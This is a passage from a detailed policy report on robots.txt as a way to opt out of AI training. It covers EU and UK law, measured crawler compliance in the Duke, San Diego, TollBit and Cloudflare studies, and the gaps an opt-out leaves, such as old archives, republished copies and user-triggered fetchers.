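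The measure covers only crawlers that gather data for mining and training, not user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI can therefore comply without making ChatGPT-User obey robots.txt.

Signatories also commit to publish information about their crawlers and to let rightholders receive updates automatically, for instance through a web feed. OpenAI's RSS feed and Google's changelog both fit that description. However, the Code only "encourages" companies with a search engine to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's place in the index.

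**Other ways to opt out.** Signatories also commit to comply with machine-readable protocols other than robots.txt if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. On 1 December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to draw up a list of such protocols, which it plans to review at least every two years. With a list, publishers would know which signals signatories have to recognise, and developers would know what to build. In November 2026 Szpunar still described uniform standards as on the way.

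IPTC recommended thirteen opt-out techniques to publishers in March 2026, and the AI Preferences drafts would add another. One existing option, TDMRep, lets a site reserve its text and data mining rights in a dedicated file. Of the publishers in IPTC's survey that block GPTBot, only 4% have that file, so a test of wide adoption would currently favour robots.txt.

Some creators need an opt-out signal that travels with the work. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, gives the example of someone whose work circulates as a file by email or through a sharing service, where robots.txt is irrelevant. Metadata inside the file could carry the reservation. If the Commission's list contained only website protocols, these creators would have no recognised way to use their right to opt out.

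By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and some smaller companies had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it did not commit to the robots.txt measure. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the first list of signatories. In November 2026 Cooper described the signatories as most of the largest American and European model companies.

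Under Article 53(4), providers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and may have more to explain to the AI Office. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and it gives no protection against a copyright claim.

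Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but if a publisher's robots.txt rule is a valid reservation, Article 53 still requires Meta, like OpenAI, to have a policy for identifying and complying with it. By not signing, Meta avoids only the more specific commitment to follow every robots.txt instruction to its training crawlers, including those that have nothing to do with copyright.

### How binding each instrument is

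| | Copyright Directive | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone who copies works in the EU, through national law | Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | Companies that sign |
| Duty | Not to mine reserved works without a licence or another exception | To have a policy for identifying and complying with reservations | To use crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt |
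| Who can enforce it | The rightholder, in a national court | The Commission, through the AI Office | Nobody directly; the AI Office considers it when applying the Act |
| Possible consequences | Injunctions and damages | Orders, withdrawal of a model, fines | Difficulty in showing compliance with the Act |
| Main uncertainty | Which reservations are valid | How far a policy must succeed in practice | Which signals count besides robots.txt |

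The Code has the clearest rule about robots.txt but the least legal force. A publisher that wants money or a court order still has to rely on the Directive, so it needs a reservation of rights that a judge will accept.

### A publisher that blocks only GPTBot

Suppose a publisher in Leipzig has this robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In March a startup that has signed the Code launches a new crawler, copies 20,000 of the publisher's articles onto servers in Germany and uses them to train a commercial model.

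The publisher is well protected against OpenAI. The robots.txt line is probably a valid reservation, so OpenAI would infringe copyright if it used GPTBot to copy the articles for training in the EU. OpenAI has also committed to following the line and must have a policy for complying with it.

However, no group in the robots.txt file applies to the startup's crawler, so it can fetch everything and still comply with the Code. The Act requires the startup to have a policy for identifying reservations, but there may be none to identify. Any remaining duty would have to come from the Directive.

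The publisher could argue that Article 4(3) is about reserving a use, not excluding a particular user, so blocking a well-known training crawler makes its objection to AI training obvious. The startup has the better case. It would answer that the law requires an express reservation, that the Amsterdam court rejected a similar argument, and that publishers often treat one AI company differently from another. The survey evidence supports the last point. In IPTC's sample, 14% of the publishers that block GPTBot don't block ClaudeBot, and some of them may have done so deliberately.

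Many publishers have gaps like this. In IPTC's sample, 13.4% block DeepSeekBot and 6.3% block a crawler named Grok, far fewer than block GPTBot. Some of the difference may be deliberate, but publishers have also had less time to hear about the newer crawlers.

In June the publisher notices the new crawler and adds a group for the shared training signal, `__usage_ai-training`. The startup has never promised to honor that signal. In the United States it might therefore be free to ignore it, but under the Directive a valid reservation applies whether or not the company has agreed to it. If a court accepts the signal as machine-readable, copying more articles for training in July would be unlawful without a licence.

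The startup copied the 20,000 articles from March while the exception still applied, and Article 4(2) allows it to keep the copies for as long as it needs them for mining. The Hamburg appeal court likewise judged the agency's terms as of the time of the copying. The publisher could still argue that each new training run makes further copies, and that those made after June need their own exception. The text of Article 4 does not settle this, so publishers are safer reserving their rights before a new crawler arrives.

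### Robots.txt in data protection law

Web pages also contain personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects separately from copyright. In summer 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI. According to *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (Hinfey, 2026), the guidelines would require private companies to leave out sites that "clearly oppose" scraping through technical measures such as robots.txt or CAPTCHAs.

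Under the draft, robots.txt also helps determine whether a company has a "legitimate interest" in collecting personal data, one of the legal grounds for doing so without consent. That depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. In one of the Board's examples, users cannot reasonably expect outsiders to scrape their posts for AI development, because the platform prohibits scraping in robots.txt, uses CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data.

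Hinfey has an interest in the outcome because she is the chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells web scraping services. She raises a serious concern that platforms, not their users, write robots.txt files, so a large platform could shut out its competitors while it continues to use the same data. Her other main argument is less convincing. The draft accepts that the absence of a robots.txt file does not mean that people consent to scraping, and she concludes that its presence cannot amount to a prohibition. But consent under the GDPR requires a clear act by the person concerned, whereas a reasonable expectation can depend on many circumstances, including the rules of the site where someone chose to post.

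The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. The final guidelines will not be law, but national regulators will probably follow them. The guidelines could then give robots.txt some legal weight even where copyright does not apply, for instance on pages that contain only facts about people.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU without implementing the Directive, and its own mining exception covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model therefore generally needs a licence, even if the owner has not used robots.txt to opt out. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4. After strong opposition from musicians, writers and publishers, the government said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. Companies can easily avoid the stricter British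 rule by training abroad. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' argument that Stability AI's image model, trained outside the country, was itself an infringing copy. British site owners can also rely on the competition authority's measures on Google, which do not depend on copyright.

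## How often AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Most large AI companies have said their crawlers respect robots.txt, and many have signed a European code that commits them to doing so. Academics and firms that sell bot controls have tried to check whether the crawlers comply. Their results range from almost complete compliance to one fetcher making 42% of its requests to sites that had refused it. Much of the difference comes from what each of them counted.

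### What a server log can show

A crawler complies with a robots.txt file if, once it has had time to read the current version, it requests no page that the file disallows for that crawler. The site's server log records the time, page and network address of each request, along with the name the visitor gave. The site's owner can compare the log with the rules and count the requests that broke them.

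The log records fetching but not use, so no study of logs can test whether a company obeys Google-Extended or the shared training signal.

A chatbot can answer from a stored copy of a page, so its use of the page may not appear in the site's log. TollBit (2025), a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, built one-page websites displaying a code that changed every second, and asked several chatbots for the code hundreds of times. ChatGPT repeated the same code for about 30 minutes before it fetched the page again, and Gemini did so for about 15. Claude was still giving its first code when the test ended after 16 days. TollBit's pages were open to every bot, but if an owner had blocked bots in robots.txt on the second day, the log could have contained no violations for two weeks while Claude kept answering from its old copy.

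The measured compliance rate also depends on whether you count sites or requests. Suppose a fetcher makes 1,000 requests in a month. Ten sites disallow it in robots.txt, and it takes one page from each of five of them. It has ignored half of the sites that disallow it, but only 0.5% of its requests broke a rule. News reports often don't make clear which kind of figure they are giving.

### Four rule files on a Duke University website

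The most detailed experiment comes from Duke University. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, collected logs from 36 of the university's websites for 40 days in February and March 2025 and identified 130 bots by the names they gave. They tested different rules on only one of these sites, which they chose because bots visited it often. It used four robots.txt files in turn, each for two weeks:

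1. The original file closed three minor paths and left the rest of the site open.
2. The next file kept those rules and asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. Many sites make this request, known as a crawl delay, although it is not part of the robots.txt standard.
3. The third closed everything except one folder, /page-data/.
4. The last closed the whole site.

At the university's request, eight bots, including Googlebot and Microsoft's bingbot, were exempt from the last two files.

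Kim and colleagues gave each bot a compliance ratio between 0 and 1. For the full block, the ratio is the share of the bot's requests that were for robots.txt, the only address it was still allowed to visit. A bot that made 40 requests, 10 of them for robots.txt, would score 0.25. For the third file, requests for the open folder also counted as compliant. For the crawl delay, the ratio is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds.

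The score depends on how often a bot reads robots.txt as well as how many forbidden pages it takes, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that the bot obeyed a quarter of the time. If two bots each take 30 forbidden pages, one that reads robots.txt ten times scores 0.25, while one that reads it once scores 1 ÷ 31, or about 0.03. Scores close to 1 are easy to interpret, but differences among low scores mean little.

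The table gives the average ratio for some types of bot, giving more weight to bots that made more requests. SEO crawlers analyse websites to help the sites rank higher in search results. Headless browsers are ordinary browsers that a program controls.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| AI training crawlers | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 |
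| AI search crawlers | 0.895 | 0.673 | 0.348 |
| SEO crawlers | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.777 | 0.365 | 0.186 |
| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |
| All bots, including other types | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The bottom row supports this, but part of the decline comes from how they measured compliance. A bot that made a single request from an address automatically scored 1 for the crawl delay, and many bots already left 30 seconds between pages under the original file. A high crawl-delay score therefore doesn't show that a bot read or obeyed the rule.

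The decline also doesn't hold for AI crawlers taken together. Almost 60% of the requests during the full block came from search engine crawlers and a mixed group of "other" bots, which scored 0.016. When the three AI categories are combined and weighted by their requests, they score about 0.78 for the delay, 0.32 for the single open folder and 0.72 for the full block, so they obeyed the full block far better than the slightly looser file before it.

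The "AI assistants" row has exactly the same scores as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so that category seems to consist of one fetcher. ChatGPT-User scored 0.131 when one folder was open and 1.000 when the site was closed, while OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, went from 0.305 to 1.000. The reason is unclear, because both files contained the same line closing the site and differed only in the exception for the folder. Perhaps the two crawlers kept using an old copy of the rules for part of the first fortnight. Both requested the new file during that fortnight, but Kim and colleagues report only fortnightly totals, so it is unclear whether the forbidden requests came before or after.

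Of the 47 bots that Kim and colleagues examined in each of the last two tests, 15 never requested robots.txt. On three other Duke sites, AI assistants and AI search crawlers were the slowest to check for changes, and fewer than 40% of them re-read the file at least once a week. Every bot obeyed the rules on those three sites, but the rules blocked only an error page and a secure area, which most crawlers have no reason to visit.

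### Two small websites in San Diego

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at the University of California San Diego, ran a simpler test for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. They set up two websites with some text, images and links. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers through the wildcard group, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The team linked to both sites from pages they controlled and watched for six months, from September 2024 to March 2025, to see which crawlers visited. They checked visitors' network addresses as well as their names.

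Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. The visit came from an OpenAI IP address, but Liu and colleagues had not asked ChatGPT to visit and could not explain why it did.

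When ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot were told to open the pages in November 2024, both companies' fetchers requested robots.txt first and did not fetch the pages. Meta's requests came under the names FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent, never under Meta-ExternalFetcher, the name Meta gives for fetches that users request. Meta-ExternalAgent is also the name of Meta's training crawler, so a site owner could not have reliably blocked training crawls while allowing users' requests, or the reverse.

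The worst results came from crawlers run by outside developers' apps in ChatGPT's store. Liu and colleagues tested the 5,000 most popular apps and found 23 such crawlers. One read robots.txt and obeyed it, one requested the file incorrectly because of a bug, one usually skipped it, and 20 never requested it. A user who asks ChatGPT to open a page may not notice any difference between these apps and ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI's statements about its own crawlers don't cover the apps' crawlers.

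The experiment used two new websites with almost no content to collect, so a crawler that obeyed robots.txt there might not obey it on a newspaper's archive. But it has a major advantage over studies of ordinary traffic, because both sites barred crawlers from the start and no crawler could have been following an older, more permissive robots.txt file.

### TollBit's quarterly figures

Publishers most often cite figures from TollBit's regular reports, which cover its own customers' sites. TollBit sells a paywall for bots and runs a marketplace where AI companies can pay for content, and publishers have more reason to use both if bots ignore robots.txt. Its data come from thousands of real sites and shouldn't be dismissed, but this commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how TollBit counts.

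| Period | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| March 2025 | More than 26 million | AI scrapes that bypassed robots.txt |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | AI bot scrapes that bypassed robots.txt |
| October to December 2025 | 42% | Scrapes by ChatGPT-User on sites that had disallowed it |
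| January to June 2026 | About 15% | AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites |

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), its report on the first quarter, gives the figure for March 2025, and its next report gives both the 3.3% and the 13.26%. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives the 30% and 42% for late 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives the same two numbers, but they also come from TollBit, so it does not independently confirm them.

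The rise from 3.3% to 30% in a year may mean that crawlers have become much less obedient, but a change in the kind of traffic could also explain part of it. According to Digiday, training crawls in TollBit's data fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits from bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions rose by about 33%. Suppose there were 100 requests of each kind at the start, and that training crawlers always obeyed robots.txt while fetchers never did. The share of violations would have risen from 50% to 61% without any bot changing its behaviour. New rules also raise the share, because a request that was allowed last month becomes a violation once the owner adds a Disallow line. TollBit calls the growth in such rules during the second quarter of 2025 relatively modest, so they are unlikely to explain much of the earlier rise.

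The 15% figure for Europe comes from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. Southern reported it in August 2026 as the share of "identified AI page-fetchers" that reached disallowed URLs, and PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) relied on Southern's article. As Southern words it, the figure counts fetchers, whereas the earlier percentages count requests. It also leaves out training crawlers and sites outside Europe. Because of these differences, comparing it with the earlier 30% doesn't show that AI companies have become more compliant.

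The figure for ChatGPT-User also changed as others repeated it. Southern wrote that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, the search company You.com's crawler, each accessed disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them, and that ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites. Two days later, the headline of a Russian report, *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, 2026), said that ChatGPT-User bypassed the file on 54% of the *pages* checked. Southern's version is more plausible because it fits the comparison between sites in the rest of the article. But a share of sites doesn't show how many pages ChatGPT-User took from each.

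PPC Land points out that a fetcher can't violate a rule that no site has written, so a low violation count may mean only that site owners haven't heard of the fetcher. In TollBit's data, 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User and 13% disallow Perplexity-User, compared with 26% for each in North America.

It is also unclear how far the European results apply beyond TollBit's customers. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* says the 2026 report covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. AI bots ignored robots.txt rules nearly three times as often on the median European site as on the median North American one. TollBit's cofounder Olivia Joslin suggested that AI companies may be looking for text in more languages. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, made a similar suggestion but added that the mix of publishers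 among TollBit's customers could be responsible. Cloudflare and DataDome, which sell protection against bots, don't see the same regional gap in their data, but they compared the amount of bot traffic, not how often bots disobeyed robots.txt.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports far higher compliance than TollBit, with bots following robots.txt 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. That figure includes all bots, even search engines that have obeyed the file for decades. AI-related bots make up 28% of the bot traffic. If both percentages describe the same visits, AI bots broke the rules in at most about 5% of theirs, even if they committed every violation, which is still far below TollBit's 30%. Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files automatically, so it benefits if the file appears to work, while TollBit benefits if it appears to fail. Their customers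 probably differ too, since publishers that want AI companies to pay are likely to have more rules against AI bots, and more content that those companies want, than the average website.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known accusation against a single company is the one Cloudflare made against the AI search company Perplexity on 4 August 2025. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting content from their sites after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them at the network level. Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, gave each a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots, and asked Perplexity questions about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages.

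Cloudflare concluded that when sites turned Perplexity's declared crawlers away, the company sometimes fetched pages with a program that did not identify itself. It estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the undeclared traffic. It also ran its Perplexity test on ChatGPT, whose fetcher read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

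Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misunderstood both the traffic and Perplexity's product. It said that most of the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, which rents cloud browsers to many customers, and that Perplexity used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant that opens a page because a person asked about it is not a crawler and should have the same access as that person. A spokesperson dismissed Cloudflare's article as a sales pitch.

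Cloudflare had a commercial interest, since it offers bot blocking and had launched a system for charging crawlers a month earlier. Perplexity's answer about BrowserBase is a serious objection to the estimate of 3 to 6 million, because it is difficult to tell from outside which customer of a shared service sent a request. But it doesn't explain the test results. The domains were new and unlisted, so Perplexity had no obvious way to describe their contents unless it, or someone acting for it, had fetched the pages after Cloudflare asked about them.

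The argument about users is stronger when applied to robots.txt. Every fetch in the test followed a question, and Southern notes that Perplexity says its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores the file. Fetching a disallowed page for a user therefore did not by itself contradict anything Perplexity had said. Failing to identify the visitor is much harder to defend, because it prevents a site owner from finding out about the visit or refusing it by other means, and a company that believes it is entitled to fetch a page for a user could do so under its own name.

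### Why violations are hard to count

Any scraper can call itself GPTBot, and a site owner who counts these impostors as GPTBot will wrongly attribute their requests to OpenAI. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each bot normally used. For example, 99.76% of requests under GPTBot's name came from one Microsoft network, so those from elsewhere were probably fake. They found signs of impersonation for 18 bots, but few suspicious requests. These included 33 of the 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name and 381 of the 15,132 under the name of the Chinese search engine Baidu's crawler. Duke's security systems had already removed some impostors, so an unprotected site may well see more. An owner can usually tell whether a request is genuine by checking its address against the operator's published list, if there is one.

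Crawlers that give no name cause the opposite error, since a study that identifies bots by name will miss them. TollBit says that Perplexity's Comet browser looks like an ordinary Chrome user in a site's logs, and that some AI developers now pay other firms to fetch pages for them. It also recorded about 45 million requests from a visitor identified only as "Google", which appeared when people used Gemini to look at a site. The requests came from Google's addresses, but Google's documentation did not mention the name at the time. None of this traffic would count against the crawlers that AI companies have disclosed to site owners. A company's measured compliance could improve if it moved its least welcome requests to a contractor.

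The standard lets crawlers use a day-old copy of robots.txt, so requests on the day after a change are not good evidence of disobedience. Amazon's crawler may keep its copy for up to 30 days, so it could miss a version completely if a researcher changes the file every two weeks, as at Duke. Amazon would then be departing from the standard because its crawler updated slowly, not because it decided to ignore the site owner.

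User-requested fetches are the largest source of disagreement. According to Southern, TollBit counts any request for a disallowed URL as a bypass, whatever the operator has said. This is the right way to count for a site owner who wants to know whether robots.txt keeps a fetcher out, but it is a poor test of whether a company has kept its word. OpenAI has said since December 2025 that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, so a visit from that fetcher today might count as a bypass without breaking a promise. The 15% figure for European sites covers only user-requested fetchers, so it doesn't measure whether training crawlers obey.

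Some statistics on robots.txt don't measure compliance. ScalePost found that only 0.15% of four companies' requests were for robots.txt, but that share depends on how many pages the crawlers fetch as well as how often they check the rules. If a crawler reads the file once a day, as the standard expects, and fetches 1,000 allowed pages that day, it complies fully, yet only about 0.1% of its requests (1 ÷ 1,001) are for robots.txt. The share would be higher, at 2.3% (24 ÷ 1,024), for a crawler that read the file every hour and fetched 1,000 forbidden pages a day.

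The Duke ratio for a full block uses the same fraction, which makes sense there because every other page was closed. ScalePost's figure could be evidence of disobedience only if it covered sites that completely blocked the crawlers in question.

### Whether companies that promise compliance comply more

Kim and colleagues also recorded whether the operators of 28 bots had publicly promised to respect robots.txt. Of the 18 bots whose operators had promised, 11 scored above 0.9 when robots.txt closed the whole site. None of the other ten, whose operators had made no promise or whose position was unknown, scored above 0.4.

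Seven operators therefore seem to have broken their promises, but several have an excuse. Microsoft's and Skype's preview tools, and a third called Iframely, load a page to create a preview when someone shares a link, so they are more like user-triggered fetchers than crawlers. Yandex, the Russian search engine, scored 0.363, but its crawler was one of the eight that the university had exempted. The clearest failures are two SEO crawlers, BrightEdge (0) and DataForSEOBot (0.024).

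Applebot scored 0.043 at Duke but obeyed both San Diego sites. Apple says that if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot. The Duke file let Googlebot in and did not mention Applebot, while neither San Diego file made an exception for Googlebot. Applebot may therefore have followed Apple's policy in both places, but at Duke that would have meant disregarding the site's instructions, because under the standard it should have followed the file's wildcard group.

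The table compares the two experiments for the main AI crawlers. A dash means that there is no result.

| Crawler | Promise at the time | Duke, one folder open | Duke, whole site closed | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Yes | 0.444 | 0.043 | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| GPTBot | Yes | 0.305 | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Yes | – | – | Obeyed |
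| Meta-ExternalAgent | None found | – | – | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | Yes | 0.131 | 1.000 | Obeyed when asked to visit; skipped the file on one other visit |
| PerplexityBot | Disputed | 0.900 | 0.202 | Did not visit |
| Bytespider | No | 0.000 | 0.028 | Read the file and ignored it |

The experiments agree that GPTBot and ClaudeBot, the training crawlers of the best-known American companies, stayed out of every site that was completely closed to them. They also agree about Bytespider, whose operator never promised to obey robots.txt. The entry for PerplexityBot is uncertain because Kim and colleagues recorded that Perplexity had made no such promise, while Liu and colleagues and TollBit say that it had. If Perplexity did make the promise, PerplexityBot's score of 0.202 means the company broke it.

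In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit reported that crawlers from OpenAI, Meta, Perplexity, Amazon and ByteDance all bypassed robots.txt "at times". That statement grouped crawlers by company, so OpenAI's bypasses could have come from ChatGPT-User, GPTBot or both. Ziff Davis has accused OpenAI of using GPTBot to take pages closed by robots.txt, and Reddit has made a similar accusation against Anthropic, but no court has ruled on whether either accusation is true. Two experiments on three small or medium-sized sites cannot rule out that a crawler behaves differently on a large publisher's site.

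On the whole, companies that promise to obey robots.txt do so more than companies that don't, at least when crawling under their own names. The promise is probably not the cause. A company whose crawler already obeys robots.txt loses nothing by saying so, and one whose crawler doesn't would be foolish to promise it, since any site owner can check their server logs. The promise still helps site owners predict which crawlers are likely to stay away.

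Companies make different promises about whether their user-triggered fetchers obey robots.txt. Anthropic says that Claude-User does, and in TollBit's caching test it read the file before opening the page. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, stayed out of sites that disallowed it in San Diego in November 2024, at Duke in early 2025 and in Cloudflare's test that August. But TollBit's figure of 42% for ChatGPT-User covers October to December 2025, and until 9 December OpenAI's page still listed it among the agents that site owners could manage through robots.txt. Unless nearly all of those visits came in the last three weeks of the year, ChatGPT-User was already ignoring many sites' rules before OpenAI revised the page.

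## What an opt-out leaves uncovered even when crawlers obey it

An AI company can truthfully say that its crawler follows a site's robots.txt file and still train on the site's pages, because that promise covers only the requests its own crawler makes. A promise not to use the content would also have to cover copies that other people made and copies from years ago. AI companies mostly make statements about their crawlers, but an owner who opts out of training presumably cares more about whether the content is used.

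Suppose a newspaper in Leeds published an investigation into unsafe flats in May 2022. In January 2024 it used robots.txt to disallow every training crawler, including Common Crawl's CCBot, as well as Google-Extended. It continued to allow search crawlers because it needs the readers. Even if every training crawler has obeyed the file since then, the investigation can still reach an AI model in several ways.

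### Copies made before the block

Crawlers could collect the article for 20 months before the newspaper refused them. A company that collected it may still have the text in a dataset, and the text may also have influenced a model's parameters. Deleting the stored text is easy, but reliably removing one article's influence from a finished model requires retraining the model without it. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, describes such content as "baked into the models" and says that a block prevents only future training.

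Google also told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to the models behind its AI search features. The CMA reported this in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision on how Google may use publishers' pages, and did not require Google to remove the content.

The companies have less excuse for reusing stored text. Google confirmed to the CMA that it could stop withheld pages from being used again to fine-tune those models, that is, to train them further for a particular task. A company can therefore apply a new opt-out to old copies the next time it trains. The CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary* records that publishers asked whether Google would have to delete their content from its internal databases. The CMA answered that its draft would stop Google from using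 the content for grounding and for training future models outside search.

Anthropic's wording covers only "future materials". Read literally, it would let the company train its next model on a copy of the investigation from 2022.

### Archives and bought data

The newspaper's rule for CCBot keeps the investigation out of Common Crawl's later archives. But a company that downloads a 2022 archive gets the investigation without sending the newspaper a request. Publishers seem aware of this. Rijo cites a December 2025 survey in which the software vendor BuzzStream found that 75% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked CCBot and 62% blocked GPTBot.

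A company could still respect the newspaper's opt-out by checking each site's current robots.txt file before training on an old archive and dropping the pages of sites that now opt out. The Internet Archive used to do something similar, hiding old copies of sites whose current files excluded its crawler.

This works only if the company knows where each text came from. Common Crawl records the address of every page, but people who clean and repackage its archives may not keep the addresses. In a response to the CMA's consultation, Rethans warned that open-source datasets often lack source information even when their makers obtained the content legally.

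OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta don't explicitly promise on their crawler pages to apply opt-outs to data that somebody else collected. OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording on training could be read to cover such data, but neither company has confirmed that reading.

A company can also pay others for the pages, as TollBit says some AI developers do. Even a signatory of the European Code of Practice that buys a finished dataset could argue that nobody crawled anything on its behalf.

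Google faces a more explicit rule in Britain. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* bars Google from trying to get round a publisher's refusal by acquiring the content "through other sources". The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* give the example of knowingly paying a third party to crawl a site that has opted out. However, the CMA considers it reasonable for Google to acquire the same content through open-source datasets if the datasets' creators obtained it legally.

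Many publishers objected to that exception. The European Publishers Council asked for safeguards against both open-source datasets and "secondary scraping". The CMA replied that its requirement concerns content Google collects by crawling the web, and that anyone can use open-source datasets. This is a sensible answer from a competition regulator, because Google gains no advantage over its rivals from a dataset they can all download. But it doesn't help the newspaper, whose article may be in the dataset even if its robots.txt file now disallows crawling.

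A commercial dataset falls between the CMA's two examples. Google would presumably break the rule if it bought one to get pages that publishers had refused. It is much less clear whether Google would break the rule if it bought the dataset for another reason and some refused pages happened to be in it.

An AI company can also get the article through another company's search index. Fox notes that Claude searches the web with Brave, and that blocking Googlebot also blocks Brave. The newspaper allows Googlebot, so Claude might find the article through Brave even if the newspaper blocked all of Anthropic's crawlers.

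### Copies on other websites

A site's robots.txt rules do not cover copies of its articles on other sites. A partner newspaper may have republished an article under licence, a reader may have pasted it into a forum, and a blogger may have quoted three paragraphs. If those sites admit training crawlers, a crawler can collect the text there without breaking any site's rules. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 position paper that content is often "quoted, reviewed, remixed, reposted" on other domains.

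OpenAI proposed to solve this with Media Manager, the tool that missed its 2025 target. The plan was to use fingerprinting, which reduces a work to a compact code that software can compare with other files. An owner would identify a work once, and OpenAI could then exclude matching copies from training wherever it found them. This should catch the copy in the forum, but it would be less reliable for three quoted paragraphs and would probably miss a summary in the blogger's own words.

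OpenAI saw less promise in metadata embedded in the work, arguing that such metadata cannot help with older works, which make up nearly everything publicly available online.

Owners also can't reasonably expect an opt-out to cover every page that draws on their work. Anyone may repeat the facts in the investigation, and the law often allows quotation. If the newspaper's opt-out extended to every page that quoted the investigation, the newspaper would be deciding whether AI companies could train on other people's writing, including that of a blogger who was happy to let them. The newspaper has a much better claim against the unlicensed copy in the forum, because neither the tenant nor the forum had the right to offer the article to anyone.

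### Creators without a website

Many creators cannot edit the robots.txt file that covers their work, because only whoever controls a host can change its file. An illustrator who posts on a social network cannot edit the network's file, and a songwriter whose lyrics appear on someone else's site cannot edit that site's file.

A platform could add a robots.txt line for each member who asked to opt out, but crawlers might not read them all. The standard only requires crawlers to read the first 500 kibibytes of a file, which has room for about 17,000 lines such as "Disallow: /users/maria-silva/", at 30 bytes each. Tags on individual pages would work better for a large platform, but the platform would still have to offer them.

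A platform and its users may also want different things. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google for a fee. Users cannot use robots.txt to exclude Google from that deal if they object to AI training, or to admit Anthropic if they are happy for any company to train on their posts.

### Whether a fetcher acts for its user

Suppose a reader asks ChatGPT what the newspaper found out about the flats. ChatGPT-User may open the article even if robots.txt disallows it, since OpenAI says the rules may not apply to requests from users. This is grounding, not training, so OpenAI can do it while honouring every training opt-out. To stop such fetchers, an owner has to block their requests at the server, as Fox advises.

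The companies argue that the program acts for the reader, as a browser does. Anyone may open a public page, and nobody expects Firefox to check robots.txt first. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether the reader clicks a link or asks an assistant to open it, especially if the reader cannot see the screen. Some fetchers in Google's documentation fit this description well. Google Read Aloud turns pages into speech, and the Google Messages fetcher creates a preview when somebody sends a link.

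Publishers can reply that the AI company designs the program, runs it on its own servers and profits from it. A browser displays the newspaper's page, usually with its advertisements and subscription offers, while a chatbot may give the reader only a summary. The company can also keep the page for later answers, as Anthropic apparently did in TollBit's caching test.

Profit alone doesn't settle the argument, because Google also designs Chrome and profits from it. Who chooses the page matters more. A reader who pastes in the newspaper's address has chosen the page, and the assistant does much the same job as a browser. But when a reader only asks about unsafe flats, the company's software chooses the page, and it could have used a source that had not opted out.

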